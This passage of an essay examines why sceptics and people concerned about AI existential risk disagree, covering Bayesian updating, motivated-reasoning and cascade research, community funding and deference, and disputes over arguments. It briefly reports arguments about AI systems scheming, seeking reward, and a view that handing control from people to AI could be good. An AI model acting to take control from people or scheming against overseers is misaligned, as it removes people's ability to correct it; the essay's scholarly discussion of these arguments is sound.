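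*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended a Harvard talk and discussion in March 2026 about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and matched the answers that 89 of them gave before and after. Their median estimate of the risk afterwards was 70 per cent. That can't be compared directly with the concerned group's 20 per cent, because the Harvard question assumed that nobody would impede AI development and counted severe disempowerment as well as extinction. People who choose to attend such an event are also an unusual sample, and a survey taken there can't show what they would think a month later.

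### How careful people can stay apart

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start with the same probabilities, and know each other's conclusions and rationality, can't disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the assumption of identical starting probabilities as doubtful in practice. People who start with different probabilities can treat every piece of evidence the same way and still disagree for a very long time.

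Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, shows why:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if a catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of it if not)

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent (odds of 1 to 999) and a concerned person puts it at 25 per cent (1 to 3). Both then read a series of independent findings and agree that each is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

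| | Sceptic | Concerned person |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.1% | 25% |
| After one finding | 1% | 77% |
| After two | 9% | 97% |
| After three | 50% | 99.7% |

One finding widens the gap between the sceptic and the concerned person from 25 percentage points to 76, although neither has made a mistake. Each will probably think the other is unreasonable, the sceptic because the concerned person puts the risk at 77 per cent after a single finding, and the concerned person because the sceptic has read the same finding and still puts the risk at 1 per cent. The concerned person's odds stay 333 times the sceptic's however much they read together, and their probabilities come close only when the evidence is strong enough to push both near 0 or 100 per cent.

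Reassuring evidence narrows the gap between the two sides faster than alarming evidence. One finding ten times as likely if no catastrophe is coming would take the concerned person from 25 per cent to about 3, while the sceptic's estimate is already too low to fall much. The METR crux similarly narrowed the gap mainly because the concerned would become less worried if nothing happened.

The participants also interpreted the evidence differently, so different starting points can't be the whole explanation. A positive result from METR would have raised the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, but left the median concerned participant's at 25 per cent. Some concerned participants thought it would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others thought it would mean people were testing AI well enough to catch the danger.

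The two sides' starting points come partly from the comparisons they choose. Sceptics tended to note that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for a very long time. People concerned about AI risk thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Neither comparison is close, because humanity has never had to survive meeting a more intelligent species, and the extinct mammals didn't design humans.

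### Long arguments

The concerned group also gave more weight to arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Some readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary took this as a sign that the concerned were reasoning badly. One said that trusting long arguments only about AI would be special pleading. Another reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, which takes more steps than pointing out that it never has.

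The reply explains why the concerned argue as they do, but it doesn't make their arguments reliable. Long arguments about the future usually fail, and another reader thought the failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records was "an extremely strong signal" against their argument. That goes too far, because superforecasters earned their records on questions that typically closed within months, and in the tournament they were worse than the experts at foreseeing what AI would do. Their doubts are a reason for the concerned to lower their estimates somewhat, but not all the way to 0.12 per cent.

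Part of the disagreement may be about what a probability should represent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one face and might have one on each of three others. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six. People who agree about all the facts could still give different figures for AI risk, because someone who counts only demonstrated dangers will give a figure near the bottom of such a range, while someone who counts every danger that hasn't been ruled out will give one near the top.

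Bias is another possible explanation. The reader who trusted the superforecasters also argued that superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas AI safety researchers, if they are right, are among the most important people in history. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but superforecasters have an interest too, because they built their reputations on methods that rely heavily on past frequencies. Researchers could test whether the concerned group makes an exception for AI by asking both groups to judge long arguments about subjects unrelated to AI. Rosenberg and colleagues propose a similar test.

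### Sceptical forecasters and techno-optimists

Most of the sceptics were not techno-optimists, though a techno-optimist could easily cite the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk as support. No sceptic gave more than an 11.2 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by over 15 per cent in any year by 2070, and no one in the concerned group gave less than 15 per cent. Optimists such as Amodei are much closer to the concerned group in the growth they expect.

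Many sceptics also expected people to restrain AI. One of them, James, thought experts underrated "the likely extent of guardrails", and the median sceptic saw a 20 per cent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, because of its cost, a collective decision or some other reason. Andreessen wants fewer restraints, which would remove some of the grounds for the sceptics' low estimates, so he can't simply cite those estimates to argue for lighter regulation.

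Not all the sceptics found their own figures reassuring. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another argued that governments should respond in the same way to a 1 per cent chance that 60 per cent of humanity dies as to a 25 per cent chance. That isn't right if delay does serious harm. By Bostrom's break-even calculation, eliminating the smaller risk would justify slightly less than a year's delay, and eliminating the larger one about twenty years.

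## How belonging to a group can affect the weighing of evidence

Two careful people can disagree about AI risk for a long time because they started with different estimates. Most people pick up their starting estimate from colleagues, friends and writers they admire, and then revise it among the same people. Psychologists and economists have described several ways a group can shape its members' beliefs, some of which can mislead the group even when every member reasons well.

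### Protecting one's standing

An ordinary person who is wrong about climate change does no noticeable harm to the climate, but if they disagree with everyone they know, they may lose friends, trust and even work. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, infers that people have a strong personal reason to believe what their group believes. He calls the result identity-protective cognition, which means judging evidence in a way that protects one's standing in the group. He thinks the conditions for it are rare. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics work, for example, because no group treats the answer as a sign of membership.

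Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested the idea on 1,111 American adults. Each person saw a table of results from an invented study and had to say what it showed. Some of the tables were about a cream for skin rashes, and others were about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of this kind of problem:

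| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with gun control and 84 per cent of the cities without it, which suggests that gun control reduces crime. Readers who compare only the counts, 223 with 107 or with 75, can easily conclude that it makes crime worse. Kahan and colleagues could make the same numbers support either side by swapping the column headings.

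Fifty-nine per cent of people got the problem wrong. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics. When it was about handguns, skill with numbers helped mainly if the right answer suited the person's politics. Among people with low scores on a numeracy test, those whose side the data supported were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than those whose side it contradicted. Among people with high scores, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people use their skill selectively, checking the sums only when the obvious answer is unwelcome.

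This result became famous because it implied that better education might make political disputes worse. It was always less certain than its fame suggested, because the 20-point increase, from 25 to 45, had a margin of error of 16 points. The true increase could have been as small as 4 points.

Other researchers have mostly failed to replicate this finding. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one independent team that succeeded, six that failed and three that got mixed results. The original researchers had suggested that replications might be failing because they used small samples of people who were easy to recruit. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after one of the original researchers agreed that it was representative enough. They also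 preregistered the study, publishing their plan before collecting the data.

People in the new study were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But this bias was no larger among people who were good with numbers. On gun control, the original topic, the gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and about 2 points among the more numerate half.

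*Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence* (McKenna and Dunning, 2024) may explain why skill makes so little difference. Its participants also reached the right answer more often when they liked it, but often for the wrong reasons. People don't need to know any statistics to accept the first excuse they find for a conclusion they like, and statistical training did not reduce the bias.

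Only the less surprising part of Kahan's theory has therefore survived, which is that people interpret evidence somewhat in their own side's favour. Intelligent people have no good reason to think they are either immune or especially prone to this bias.

### Talking among the like-minded

In 1961 James Stoner asked people how much risk someone should take in a series of imaginary dilemmas, such as whether to leave a safe job for a promising one. After discussing the dilemmas in groups, people recommended more risk than they had on average when they answered alone. Later researchers found that groups that began on the cautious side often became more cautious. Discussion tends to move a group further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation.

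David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie asked about sixty people in Colorado, liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in the answers they gave anonymously afterwards. Views within each group also became more alike.

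One cause is which arguments the group's members hear. Suppose five people each know two arguments for a proposal that nobody else in the group knows, and all five know the same single argument against it. Before they meet, each has heard twice as many arguments for the proposal as against it. After they share their arguments, each has heard ten times as many. Nobody has given in to pressure, and it is reasonable to become more confident after hearing good new arguments. But it is a mistake to treat those eleven arguments as a fair sample, because five opponents might have produced ten against the proposal.

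A second cause is that people compare themselves with the rest of the group. Many like to be a little further than average in the direction their group admires, so they adjust their views when they learn the average. Telling people one another's positions, without any discussion, can produce some of the shift.

Discussion doesn't always polarise a group. The political scientist James Fishkin runs "deliberative polls", in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing papers and then talks in mixed groups with a moderator. These groups don't consistently move towards the extremes, so polarisation seems to come from who takes part and what they have read, rather than from discussion itself.

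### Copying the people ahead

A group can also reach the wrong conclusion without any discussion, even if every member is honest and perfectly rational. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described what they called an information cascade, in which one person after another copies earlier choices and so adds no information of their own.

Suppose people choose in turn between two options, A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Each person has a private clue that points to the right option two times in three. They can see all the earlier choices, but not other people's clues.

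1. The first person follows her clue.
2. The second person can work out the first person's clue from her choice. If his own clue agrees, he chooses the same option. If it conflicts, the two clues cancel out, and we can suppose that he follows his own.
3. If the first two people both chose A, the third knows that both their clues pointed to A. Even if her own clue points to B, she is outnumbered two to one, so she chooses A.
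4. The fourth person knows that the third would have chosen A whatever her clue was. He learns nothing from her choice, so he is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

If the first two people disagree, their clues cancel out and the third person decides as if they were the first. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one option leads by two.

The chance that both clues in a pair are right is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and the chance that both are wrong is 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases the clues conflict, and the process starts again with the next pair. Right cascades are therefore four times as common as wrong ones, so a cascade is wrong one time in five. The chance that a cascade has begun by the tenth person is 98 per cent. After that, the error rate stays at one in five however many more people join.

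This is better than choosing alone, which goes wrong one time in three. But if 101 people showed one another their clues and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. The group had this information but never used it. An outsider who sees a thousand people in a row choose A should count their agreement as two opinions.

The exact error rate depends on what people do when the clues balance. In the model in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), they toss a coin. This makes the second person's choice less informative, and the cascade is then wrong two times in seven. The order in which people speak also matters. If everyone knows that the first person's clue is slightly more reliable than the others', everyone after her copies her choice, so the group relies on one clue and is wrong about one time in three.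 Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, reduced this danger by voting in reverse order of seniority.

Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the case of patients waiting for a transplant who turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. They also point out that cascades are fragile. Because everyone knows how little evidence a cascade rests on, a single new public clue can make people start using their own information again, even after a thousand people have joined.

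The model applies only where people see others' choices but not their reasons. If people explain their evidence, or state a probability instead of picking a side, later people can learn from them and a cascade may never form. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) proves that a group can also avoid wrong cascades if its members occasionally ignore everyone else and act on their private information alone.

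Real people also copy less strictly than people in the model. Hino, Irie and colleagues (2015), in *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment*, had 307 students guess in turn which of two urns a coloured ball came from, in sequences of about 60. The students followed earlier choices more closely than their own draw, but never ignored the draw altogether. When the draw was right at least seven times in nine, the results suggested that a wrong majority would eventually correct itself, though sometimes extremely slowly. When it was right only five times in nine, a wrong majority could last indefinitely. The boundary was close to two times in three. Copying is therefore most dangerous when each person has little evidence of their own.

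### Joining because one already agrees

Members of a group may also agree because a shared view brought them together. Nearly everyone at a vegetarian society's dinner thinks people should eat less meat, but their agreement is not evidence that people should.

Suppose a good argument persuades 30 per cent of its readers and a bad one persuades 3 per cent, and the people persuaded by each form a club. Both clubs will be unanimous, so unanimity doesn't show which argument is better. Size is a poor guide too, because if ten thousand people read the good argument and a million read the bad one, the good argument's club will have 3,000 members and the bad one's will have 30,000. It would help to know how many people read each argument and were not persuaded, but those people don't join clubs. Members who later change their minds usually leave, which keeps each club unanimous.

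Selection is hard to separate from influence, since both leave friends thinking alike. The sociologist Denise Kandel separated the two by surveying American high-school students at the beginning and end of a school year. Students who became friends during the year were already unusually similar in things like marijuana use and ambition, and they grew more similar afterward. She estimated that the two processes mattered about equally. Her subjects were teenagers, though, and the balance could be quite different in a profession or a political movement.

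A group's agreement can be informative even if doubters were unlikely to join. Nearly all oncologists think chemotherapy works, and hardly anyone who doubted it would train as an oncologist, but their agreement deserves respect because they have seen what happens to patients. It helps to ask whether members saw the evidence before or after they took a side, and what became of people who examined the same evidence and chose not to belong to the group.

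### Pay, status and past statements

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed in 1995 that being assigned a side in a dispute can bias people's judgement of it. They gave pairs of people the evidence from a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000, and assigned one to argue for the motorcyclist and the other for the driver he was suing. Before negotiating, each predicted what a judge would award, and accurate predictions earned a bonus. Even so, when people knew their roles before reading the evidence, those on the motorcyclist's side predicted about $18,500 more than their opponents did. When they learned their roles only after reading, the difference was about $7,000. Much of the bias therefore came from how they read the evidence.

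Researchers still dispute how this works. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, describe a view on which money or convenience biases people only when it affects their sense of who they are. The lawsuit experiment counts somewhat against that view, because an hour in a role is too short to build an identity around it. Careers last much longer and offer status as well as pay. A person who became prominent by defending a claim has more to lose by giving it up than a newcomer does.

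People's past statements may also influence what they believe. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell the next participant that a very dull task had been enjoyable. Those who received $1 later rated the task at 1.35 on average, on a scale from −5 to 5, while those who received $20 rated it at −0.05. Festinger thought that the $20 gave students an excuse for lying, while those paid $1 eased their discomfort by coming to believe what they had said.

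A 2024 study by a team from 39 laboratories supports the effect more strongly than it supports Festinger's explanation. Nearly 5,000 people wrote essays, and those who argued against their own opinion moved towards the view they had argued for, compared with people who wrote about something neutral. But they moved about as far when the researchers told them to write the essay as when they felt free to refuse, and Festinger's theory predicts that this freedom should matter. Arguing for a view in public may well make a person believe it more, though perhaps only because they have spent time thinking of reasons for it.

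### Whether different beliefs can look like bias

Much of the research on biased reasoning faces a serious objection. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, examine its two standard designs. In one, researchers describe the same study to everybody but vary whether its result is politically welcome. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or an unfriendly source. If people judge the unwelcome version more harshly, researchers usually conclude that those people didn't want to believe it. But an unwelcome result is usually surprising too, and people have good reason to be suspicious of surprises.

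For example, suppose that half of all studies are careful and reach the right answer nine times in ten, while the other half are no better than a coin toss. Two people read a study which reports that gun bans raise crime. One began 90 per cent sure that bans cut crime, and the other was 90 per cent sure that they raise it. Bayes' rule gives these results:

| | Chance that bans cut crime, before | Chance that the study is careful | Chance that bans cut crime, after |
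|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of bans | 90% | 26% | 79% |
| Opponent of bans | 10% | 62% | 5% |

The supporter thinks the study is probably worthless and the opponent thinks it is probably sound, but neither has let their wishes affect their judgment. The same process could partly explain why the forecasters who argued about AI for eight weeks still disagreed. Druckman and McGrath (2019) make the same point about global warming in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*. They argue that the evidence for motivated reasoning fits equally well with people wanting the truth but trusting different sources.

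The objection is weaker against Kahan's experiment, in which participants had to say what a table showed, not whether it was true. Even there, people may recheck their arithmetic only when the answer surprises them.

To tell bias from ordinary updating, a study must measure what people believed beforehand separately from what they wanted to be true. It must also measure how far they trust the source and what they believe afterwards. In the example, the supporter of bans may reasonably doubt the study, but their confidence should still drop from 90 per cent to 79. A supporter whose confidence stayed the same or rose would not be updating in the ordinary way.

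Researchers also need a standard for what an unbiased answer would be. *Bayesian or biased?* calculated where each person's beliefs should have ended up, given where they began, and found that more analytical people came closer to that point. Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, ran four studies with 4,010 people. Their standard was the ratings of participants who judged a study's quality before learning its result, and so judged the method alone. Compared with these ratings, the judgements of people who knew the result were biased by both what they already believed and what they wanted. Stagnaro and colleagues also measured beliefs and politics separately, and found that allowing for prior beliefs reduced the effect of politics only from 9.3 points to 8.1.

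So prior beliefs explain part of what looks like motivated reasoning, but probably not all of it. Even these studies can't separate the two completely. Hutmacher and colleagues note that people may hold a belief in the first place because they want it to be true. Babcock and Loewenstein avoided this problem by assigning the motive at random, so the two sides started with the same beliefs on average, but researchers can't randomly assign people to spend years in a political movement.

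### What the cause of a belief can tell us

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of rejecting a belief merely because of how someone came to hold it. A boy may believe that the Earth goes round the Sun only because he wants to please his teacher, but his belief is still true. If a company pays a scientist to say that its drug is safe, the scientist may still be right, and the way to find out is to look at the trials.

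The cause of a belief matters when someone offers the belief as evidence. Suppose ten people, each right two times in three, all give the same answer to a question with two equally likely answers. If they judged independently, their agreement favours that answer by 1,024 to 1, because each opinion doubles the odds. If the last eight copied the first two, their agreement favours it by only 4 to 1. If somebody gathered the ten because they already agreed, their agreement favours neither answer, since the same person could have gathered ten who agreed on the opposite.

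Showing that a group's agreement came from copying or selection can therefore remove all its value as evidence, but doesn't make it evidence for the other side. The critic still has to answer the group's arguments.

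## Group pressures among techno-optimists and among the concerned

Techno-optimists and people concerned about AI risk accuse each other of believing whatever their friends, employers and heroes believe. Most accusers look only at the other side. Comparing the two fairly means asking the same questions about both: who joins, who funds the group, what members lose by disagreeing, whom they defer to, and whether the group has ever changed its position. Researchers have measured a few of these things by a stated method, and for others there are observed cases but no counts. Much of the rest is conjecture that fits the facts but that nobody has tested.

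### The charge that AI risk is a cult

Andreessen made the best-known accusation in his first essay of 2023. In the version a16z published, he writes that AI risk "has developed into a cult". He thinks its members sound extreme because they have "whipped themselves into a frenzy", not because they know something others don't. As evidence, he quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform society, with AI inserted in brackets. The definition's four parts fit techno-optimists about as well as they fit people concerned about AI risk.

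| Part of the definition | The concerned | Techno-optimists |
|---|---|---|
| A coming transformation will change everything | Most believe this about superintelligence | Many believe it too, and look forward to it |
| Only dramatic events can alter the outcome | True of those who want a worldwide halt, but many ask for safety research, audits or disclosure laws | Mostly false, since they expect ordinary investment to be enough if governments allow it |
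| A devoted group brings the change about or survives it | Some hope alignment researchers will save everyone, but they don't expect believers to survive a catastrophe that kills everyone else | Founders and engineers bring it about |
| A purified world rewards the believers | Those who expect extinction expect no reward | Abundance is for everybody, though investors would get more of it |

Andreessen makes the last part fit by adding that believers will be rewarded "or at least acknowledged to have been correct all along", which would be true of anyone who made a correct prediction.

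The closest match to religious prophecy comes from an enthusiast, the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Fisher and Severini recount that he calls the Singularity humanity's destiny and expects it in the mid-2040s. He answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

Some critics on the left apply the charge to both sides. Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of movements from transhumanism to effective altruism, and Torres likens the whole bundle to a religion. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world. If working together for a better world makes a community a religion, its author writes, "I'm all for religion."

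That is a good answer to an argument based on resemblance. People who feared nuclear war in the 1950s also expected a catastrophe and wanted drastic changes to prevent it, but the weapons they feared were real.

Calling a group a cult usually also implies something about its conduct, such as a leader whom nobody may contradict or punishment for leaving. Andreessen claims to see "a full panoply of cult behaviors and beliefs", but he lists only beliefs. The most serious evidence for his warning about violence came later, when prosecutors brought murder charges against several people linked to the Zizians, a small group that grew out of the same Californian circles and shared their fears about AI. The Zizians had broken with the wider community years earlier, so they are weak evidence about its ordinary members. The resemblance in doctrine can be seen in both movements, and the claim that it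 explains why people worry about AI is conjecture.

### How the concerned recruit

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives a more careful account of how the concerned came to share their beliefs. It describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with common values and common ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed and her colleagues examined four of its activities for ways in which building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

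One account of group pressure among people concerned about AI risk begins with an imagined computer science student who wants to do good. She joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), follows AI safety forums, takes a job building language models, and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the forums. By then one community has shaped her friendships, her career and her idea of good research. If she came to doubt the case for AI risk, she would have a lot to lose.

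Ahmed and colleagues observed how the community recruits and teaches, but did not measure how many students hear the arguments and decide not to join. They also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth. An engineer who reads Andreessen, joins a start-up and makes all her friends there could describe a similar experience, and so could a young economist.

Their article appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors argue that a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can publish. Readers may want to check interpretations made from such a definite standpoint, but the standpoint doesn't make the descriptions wrong.

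A prize competition can spread a community's assumptions, since the community picks the question and the judges. It can also show that the community is at least trying to hear its critics. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety, ran an essay contest on AI risk and gave one of its two first prizes to Quintin Pope for an essay attacking the comparison between AI training and evolution. Another winning essay argued that AI systems are very unlikely to become deceptive by default.

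The field's separation from universities is a more persistent problem. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, escaping academia's baggage but perhaps losing some of its strengths. One of those strengths is criticism from strangers. A journal referee may reject a paper because it is unfashionable, but may also reject it because its central claim is false, without worrying about damaging a relationship with the author.

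Research about the field can suffer from this too. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with people who work in the field, and warns that all of them were already at least partly convinced that AI is an existential risk. The interviews can therefore show how people who take the risk seriously differ in their views, but not whether an ordinary expert would be convinced.

### Who pays

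Andreessen says of AI safety researchers, "They are paid to be doomers." Funding is one of the few parts of this subject that anyone has measured. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, the field once depended on a single donor, but government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes or programmes. Investors, who expect a return, have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups.

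A researcher who depended on one foundation for funding had good reason to care what its staff thought. That pressure should have weakened as more funders appeared, although a start-up that sells safety tools has a new reason to want customers to worry.

The same analysis compares grants with research. If donors dictated what researchers thought about, topics with more funding should get more attention. But interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, while money for governance arrived before the publications did. This is some evidence against the crude version of Andreessen's claim. It is weaker than it looks because AI companies employ many interpretability researchers, whose salaries aren't grants. It also concerns only which topics people study, and donors' influence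 on their conclusions could be quite different.

Techno-optimists have much more money at stake, but an investor's stake doesn't show whether the money or the belief came first. People who expect AI to do enormous good have an obvious reason to buy shares in it. The best test would be to compare what someone wrote before and after acquiring the stake, and the founders of Mechanize are a useful case.

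Critics say the company's founders call full automation inevitable and good because they sell it, but the founders held similar views before they started the company. However, one of them, Matthew Barnett, wrote in 2023 that a gradual transfer of control from people to AI was fairly likely and would be very bad. He now thinks a peaceful, voluntary transfer would probably be good. He says he chose his words poorly in 2023 and that his views have changed less than critics infer. The evidence fits both his account and the critics', so the claim that money changed his mind remains conjecture.

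### Weak arguments that survive by repetition

The most damaging criticism of the concerned comes from one of their own researchers, Alexander Turner, who led the work on the theorems about power-seeking. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), he says the field rests partly on "fundamentally confused ideas" that people repeated and built on without checking.

Turner's main example is from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning methods typically create a system that seeks to maximise its reward, and concluded that "Reinforcement learning therefore looks unpromising." Turner replies that in modern methods the reward mostly controls how strongly training adjusts the network after each action, and need not become the network's goal. Bostrom's prediction also held up poorly, because reinforcement learning from people's ratings became the main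 tool for making language models helpful and harmless.

Turner thinks the word "reward" caused much of the confusion, since it suggests something desirable. He traces the idea from control theorists in the 1950s, who sensibly spoke of minimising a cost, to AI researchers in the 1990s, who spoke of agents maximising a reward, and then to Bostrom. Both this history and his estimate that such errors wasted tens of thousands of hours of research are guesses. He has better evidence about his own work, and says he wasted thousands of hours proving theorems about power-seeking because he had absorbed the mistake.

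His other example is the argument that schemers are likely because so many are possible. Evan Hubinger agreed that nobody can validly argue this by counting the functions a network might compute, but said he had always meant something else. A reader of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* likewise objected that the people best known for counting arguments don't endorse the version Turner attacks. The reader admitted that the bad version might be a common misreading, or that its defenders might have revised their account afterwards. A common misreading would still support a claim about groups, because it would mean that people had for years been persuaded by an argument that the people credited with it reject.

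Turner makes a strong case that some bad arguments circulated for too long, but he relies on observed examples, and nobody has counted how many of the field's central arguments share the fault. His criticism is also limited to systems that learn mostly from text and then receive light training on people's ratings, and this limit matters more now than it did in 2024. When a reader asked about long training by reward on open-ended tasks, Turner agreed that it might be seriously unwise, since a system trained to act as an agent may well become one. Companies have since done far more of this training. So the concerned may have been right to worry about agents even where their original reasons were poor. In those cases they need new reasons, and the incidents of 2026 are better ones than a count of hypothetical scheming systems.

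Techno-optimists repeat weak arguments too. They still repeat Andreessen's claim that a machine can't have goals because it isn't alive, even though AI agents now pursue goals for hours. Nobody has traced how the claim spread through his movement, as Turner did for Bostrom's error.

### Deference and the cost of disagreeing

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues complain that the AI safety community has a "central figure" in Yudkowsky but no central argument for them to answer. If they are right about his influence, the agreement among the community's members could reflect little more than his opinion.

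There is little direct data on how much people in effective altruism or AI safety defer to one another. The best measurement comes from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which the typical concerned participant expected to lower their estimate of AI risk sharply if several named alignment researchers lowered theirs. That is a lot of deference, though to several people rather than one, and it could be a sensible response to experts. Nobody has asked techno-optimists how they would react if Andreessen or Deutsch changed his mind.

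In *aog's Shortform*, the forum writer aog describes two influential clusters among people concerned about AI risk. One includes Yudkowsky's institute and PauseAI, and its members think catastrophe is likely and want to pause or stop AI. The other includes Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic, and works on practical safety techniques. aog thinks such close-knit scenes help people develop new ideas, because members share enough assumptions to take seriously what outsiders would find odd. That is plausible, but the same shared assumptions would also make a bad idea harder to reject.

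Members of these clusters also disagree openly about the probability of disaster. Estimates among the concerned range from a few per cent to Yudkowsky's near-certainty. This range is hard to reconcile with the idea of a cult that enforces a creed. It is weaker evidence that members have examined the premises nearly all of them share, because people can argue about the details of a prediction without questioning its basis.

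An exchange from 2022 suggests that disagreeing with Yudkowsky carried some social risk. He had published a long list of reasons to expect disaster, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied with a list of disagreements. Another reader then said he had written a similar list but kept it private. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!", and wondered whether people had been afraid to disagree until Christiano did. Someone else told Yudkowsky that he didn't see how his position in the community affected others. This is only one case, and it is ambiguous because Yudkowsky was asking for more dissent.

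Nobody can yet test whether a piece of alignment research would work on a superintelligence, so people judge it partly by what respected researchers think of it. Newcomers can earn respect by producing the kind of work those researchers approve of, and will later judge the next newcomers. A mistaken idea of good research could therefore last for years without anyone acting in bad faith. This is conjecture, but it fits Turner's account of his wasted hours.

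The penalty for dissent among techno-optimists is also mostly conjecture. A founder who hopes for money from Andreessen's firm has an obvious reason not to mock his manifesto, but founders who kept quiet for that reason are unlikely to say so. Buterin and Marcus do disagree in public, but neither depends on the firm, so their example shows little about people who do.

### How AI executives write about technology

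Researchers have studied how leaders write more closely among techno-optimists than among the concerned. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) looked for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He listed 19 people with great power over AI, including company heads and venture capitalists, and kept the seven who had written most about it. He then chose two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025.

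He labelled individual sentences. A promise of utopia counts towards a pro-technology score, as does a dismissal of some worry, while an admission of risk or a proposal for a non-technical remedy counts towards an opposing score. Important labels count double, and he adjusts for length. If *P* is the first score and *A* the second, then

adherence = *P* − *A*

balance = min(*P*, *A*) / (*P* + *A*)

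A text with *P* = 10 and *A* = 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third. Balance ranges from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly split one.

Both of Andreessen's texts were extreme examples of one-sided enthusiasm. His manifesto was the only one of the 14 texts that acknowledged no concern, and it dismissed concerns more often than any other. The other 13 always followed an admission of risk with a passage that justified the risk, played it down or offered a way to manage it. But the authors differed widely. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned heavily toward concern, and Pérez-Urbina classes *Machines of Loving Grace* as "benign" techno-optimism because its hopes come with serious attention to what could go wrong.

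He also measured changes over time. Five of the seven authors became more enthusiastic in their later text, and four of those five also became less balanced. Google's Sundar Pichai went from slightly critical in 2020 to strongly enthusiastic in 2025, and the investor Vinod Khosla made a similar move between 2017 and 2024. Only Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, moved the other way after the launch of ChatGPT. Pérez-Urbina suggests that technical breakthroughs, commercial competition and rivalry with China explain the general shift. This explanation is conjecture, and he warns that two texts by one person may differ only because they were written for different audiences.

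Pérez-Urbina's scoring favours his conclusion. A counterargument to a concern adds to the pro-technology score even if it is correct, and proposing a technical solution counts double. An alignment researcher who proposed a method for detecting deception in AI would score as a believer in the techno-supremacy doctrine (TSD). Pérez-Urbina chose the labels and weights himself, and calls his paper "an anti-TSD piece of discourse from a concerned techno-optimist".

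The finding about Andreessen would probably hold under a fairer scoring scheme, because his manifesto contains no admission of risk and no choice of weights can change that. But manifestos are meant to be one-sided. Nobody has scored *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the same way, and judging by its title, it might also come out as one-sided.

### Opponents as part of an identity

Effective accelerationism took its name from a joke about its opponents, and its followers use "doomer" and "decel" as insults. Defining the movement this way makes opinions about AI risk a sign of membership. When opinions signal membership, Kahan expects people to protect their standing instead of weighing evidence.

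In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) come closest to an even-handed comparison of how the movements describe outsiders. They examined three texts: *The Problem*, by Yudkowsky's institute; Andreessen's manifesto; and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that studies harms AI is already causing. For each, they asked what future it describes, whom it values, what role it gives to science, and how much choice it leaves to people.

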